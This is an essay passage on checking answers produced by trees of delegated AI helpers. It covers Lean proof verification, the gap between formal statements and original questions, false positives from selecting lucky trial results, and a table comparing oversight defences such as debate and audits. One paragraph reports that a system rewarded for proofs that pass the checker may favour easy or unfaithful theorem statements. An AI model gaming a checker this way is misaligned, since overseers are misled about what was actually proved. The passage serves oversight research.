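A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however persuasively it is written. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze still had small doubts about a difficult proof he had written with Dustin Clausen, and asked for a formal check. A team led by Johan Commelin completed it in 2022 with the proof checker Lean, after more than a year and a half of work. A reader who has never studied the theorem can now run Lean to confirm that the formal proof is valid.

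Proof checking suits a deep tree well. If Hugh sends lemmas A, B and C to copies and accepts only proofs that pass the checker, those proofs are equally reliable however many layers are below him. Among rival proofs of the same statement, only correct ones can win.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is correct, one is false because it doesn't require the set to be nonempty, and one is trivially true but unrelated to the theorem. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The trivial one is more dangerous than the false one because it would come with a valid proof, while the false one can't be proved. In a pilot study on graduate-level mathematics, 19% of an AI system's translations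 changed the meaning in some way.

A system rewarded for proofs that pass the checker has a reason to favour statements that are easy to prove. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) warns a model against this with the instruction that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" ("sorry" marks a missing proof in Lean). *AIProver* (2026) has a model find where the formal version expresses each clause of the original theorem, then look for assumptions in the formal version that the original doesn't contain.

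A person needs to compare only the final statement, and the definitions it uses, with the original question. If a supporting lemma is weaker than its author intended, the checker will reject any proof that needs the stronger version. But getting even one statement right can take a lot of work when it describes something complicated. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise its formal specification many times before it matched the intended behaviour.

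Few questions about medicine have formal proofs, but experiments can test many of them. The result of a new trial of the migraine drug would not depend on how well anyone had argued for it. But a tree can select for lucky results. Suppose twenty branches each test a different useless drug, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that at least one drug appears to work is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, and a tree that sends up only its most impressive result will then report a false positive. Repeating the test that showed a benefit cuts this risk sharply, because a useless drug has only a 5% chance of passing again, but another trial can take years.

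### What each defence covers

The table compares the defences against the three ways in which an answer can go wrong.

| Defence | Noise | Transmission bias | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source open to every node | Corrects details | May leave a slant in place | Helps if the node looks for what is missing |
| Machine-checked quotations | Catch misquotations and invented sources | Keep doubts that fall inside the quotation | Little help, since a true quotation can be one-sided |
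| Provenance and stated uncertainty | Let readers find copying errors | Preserve doubts, if helpers state them well | Expose weak support to anyone who looks |
| Random audits | Measure the error rate | Reveal errors that lean one way | Miss omissions unless they start from the sources |
| Different models or sources | Strong when errors are independent | Weak when the models share a bias | Weak when the same argument convinces them all |
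| Debate | Can expose errors that an opponent notices | Can restore doubts that a report dropped | Challenges persuasive falsehoods, but depends on the judge |
| Experiments | Shrink with more data or repetition | Bypass the chain of messages | Need a repeat, or lucky results can win |
| Proof checkers | Reject any invalid step | Don't catch drift in the statement's meaning | Reject false proofs but not irrelevant theorems |

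The official can't answer every question by checking a source. Trials alone can't settle whether fewer migraines would justify the drug's price, because that depends partly on values. Whether the drug will harm people after ten years is a factual question, but nobody can look up the answer yet. The official can record a forecast and score it later, but that will only help with future decisions. The philosophical questions that worried Steiner may never have an outside test. A tree can still check the facts that an argument uses, but to judge the argument itself, it has to rely on debate, varied readers and honest statements of doubt. The measured benefits of these methods are so far modest or mixed.
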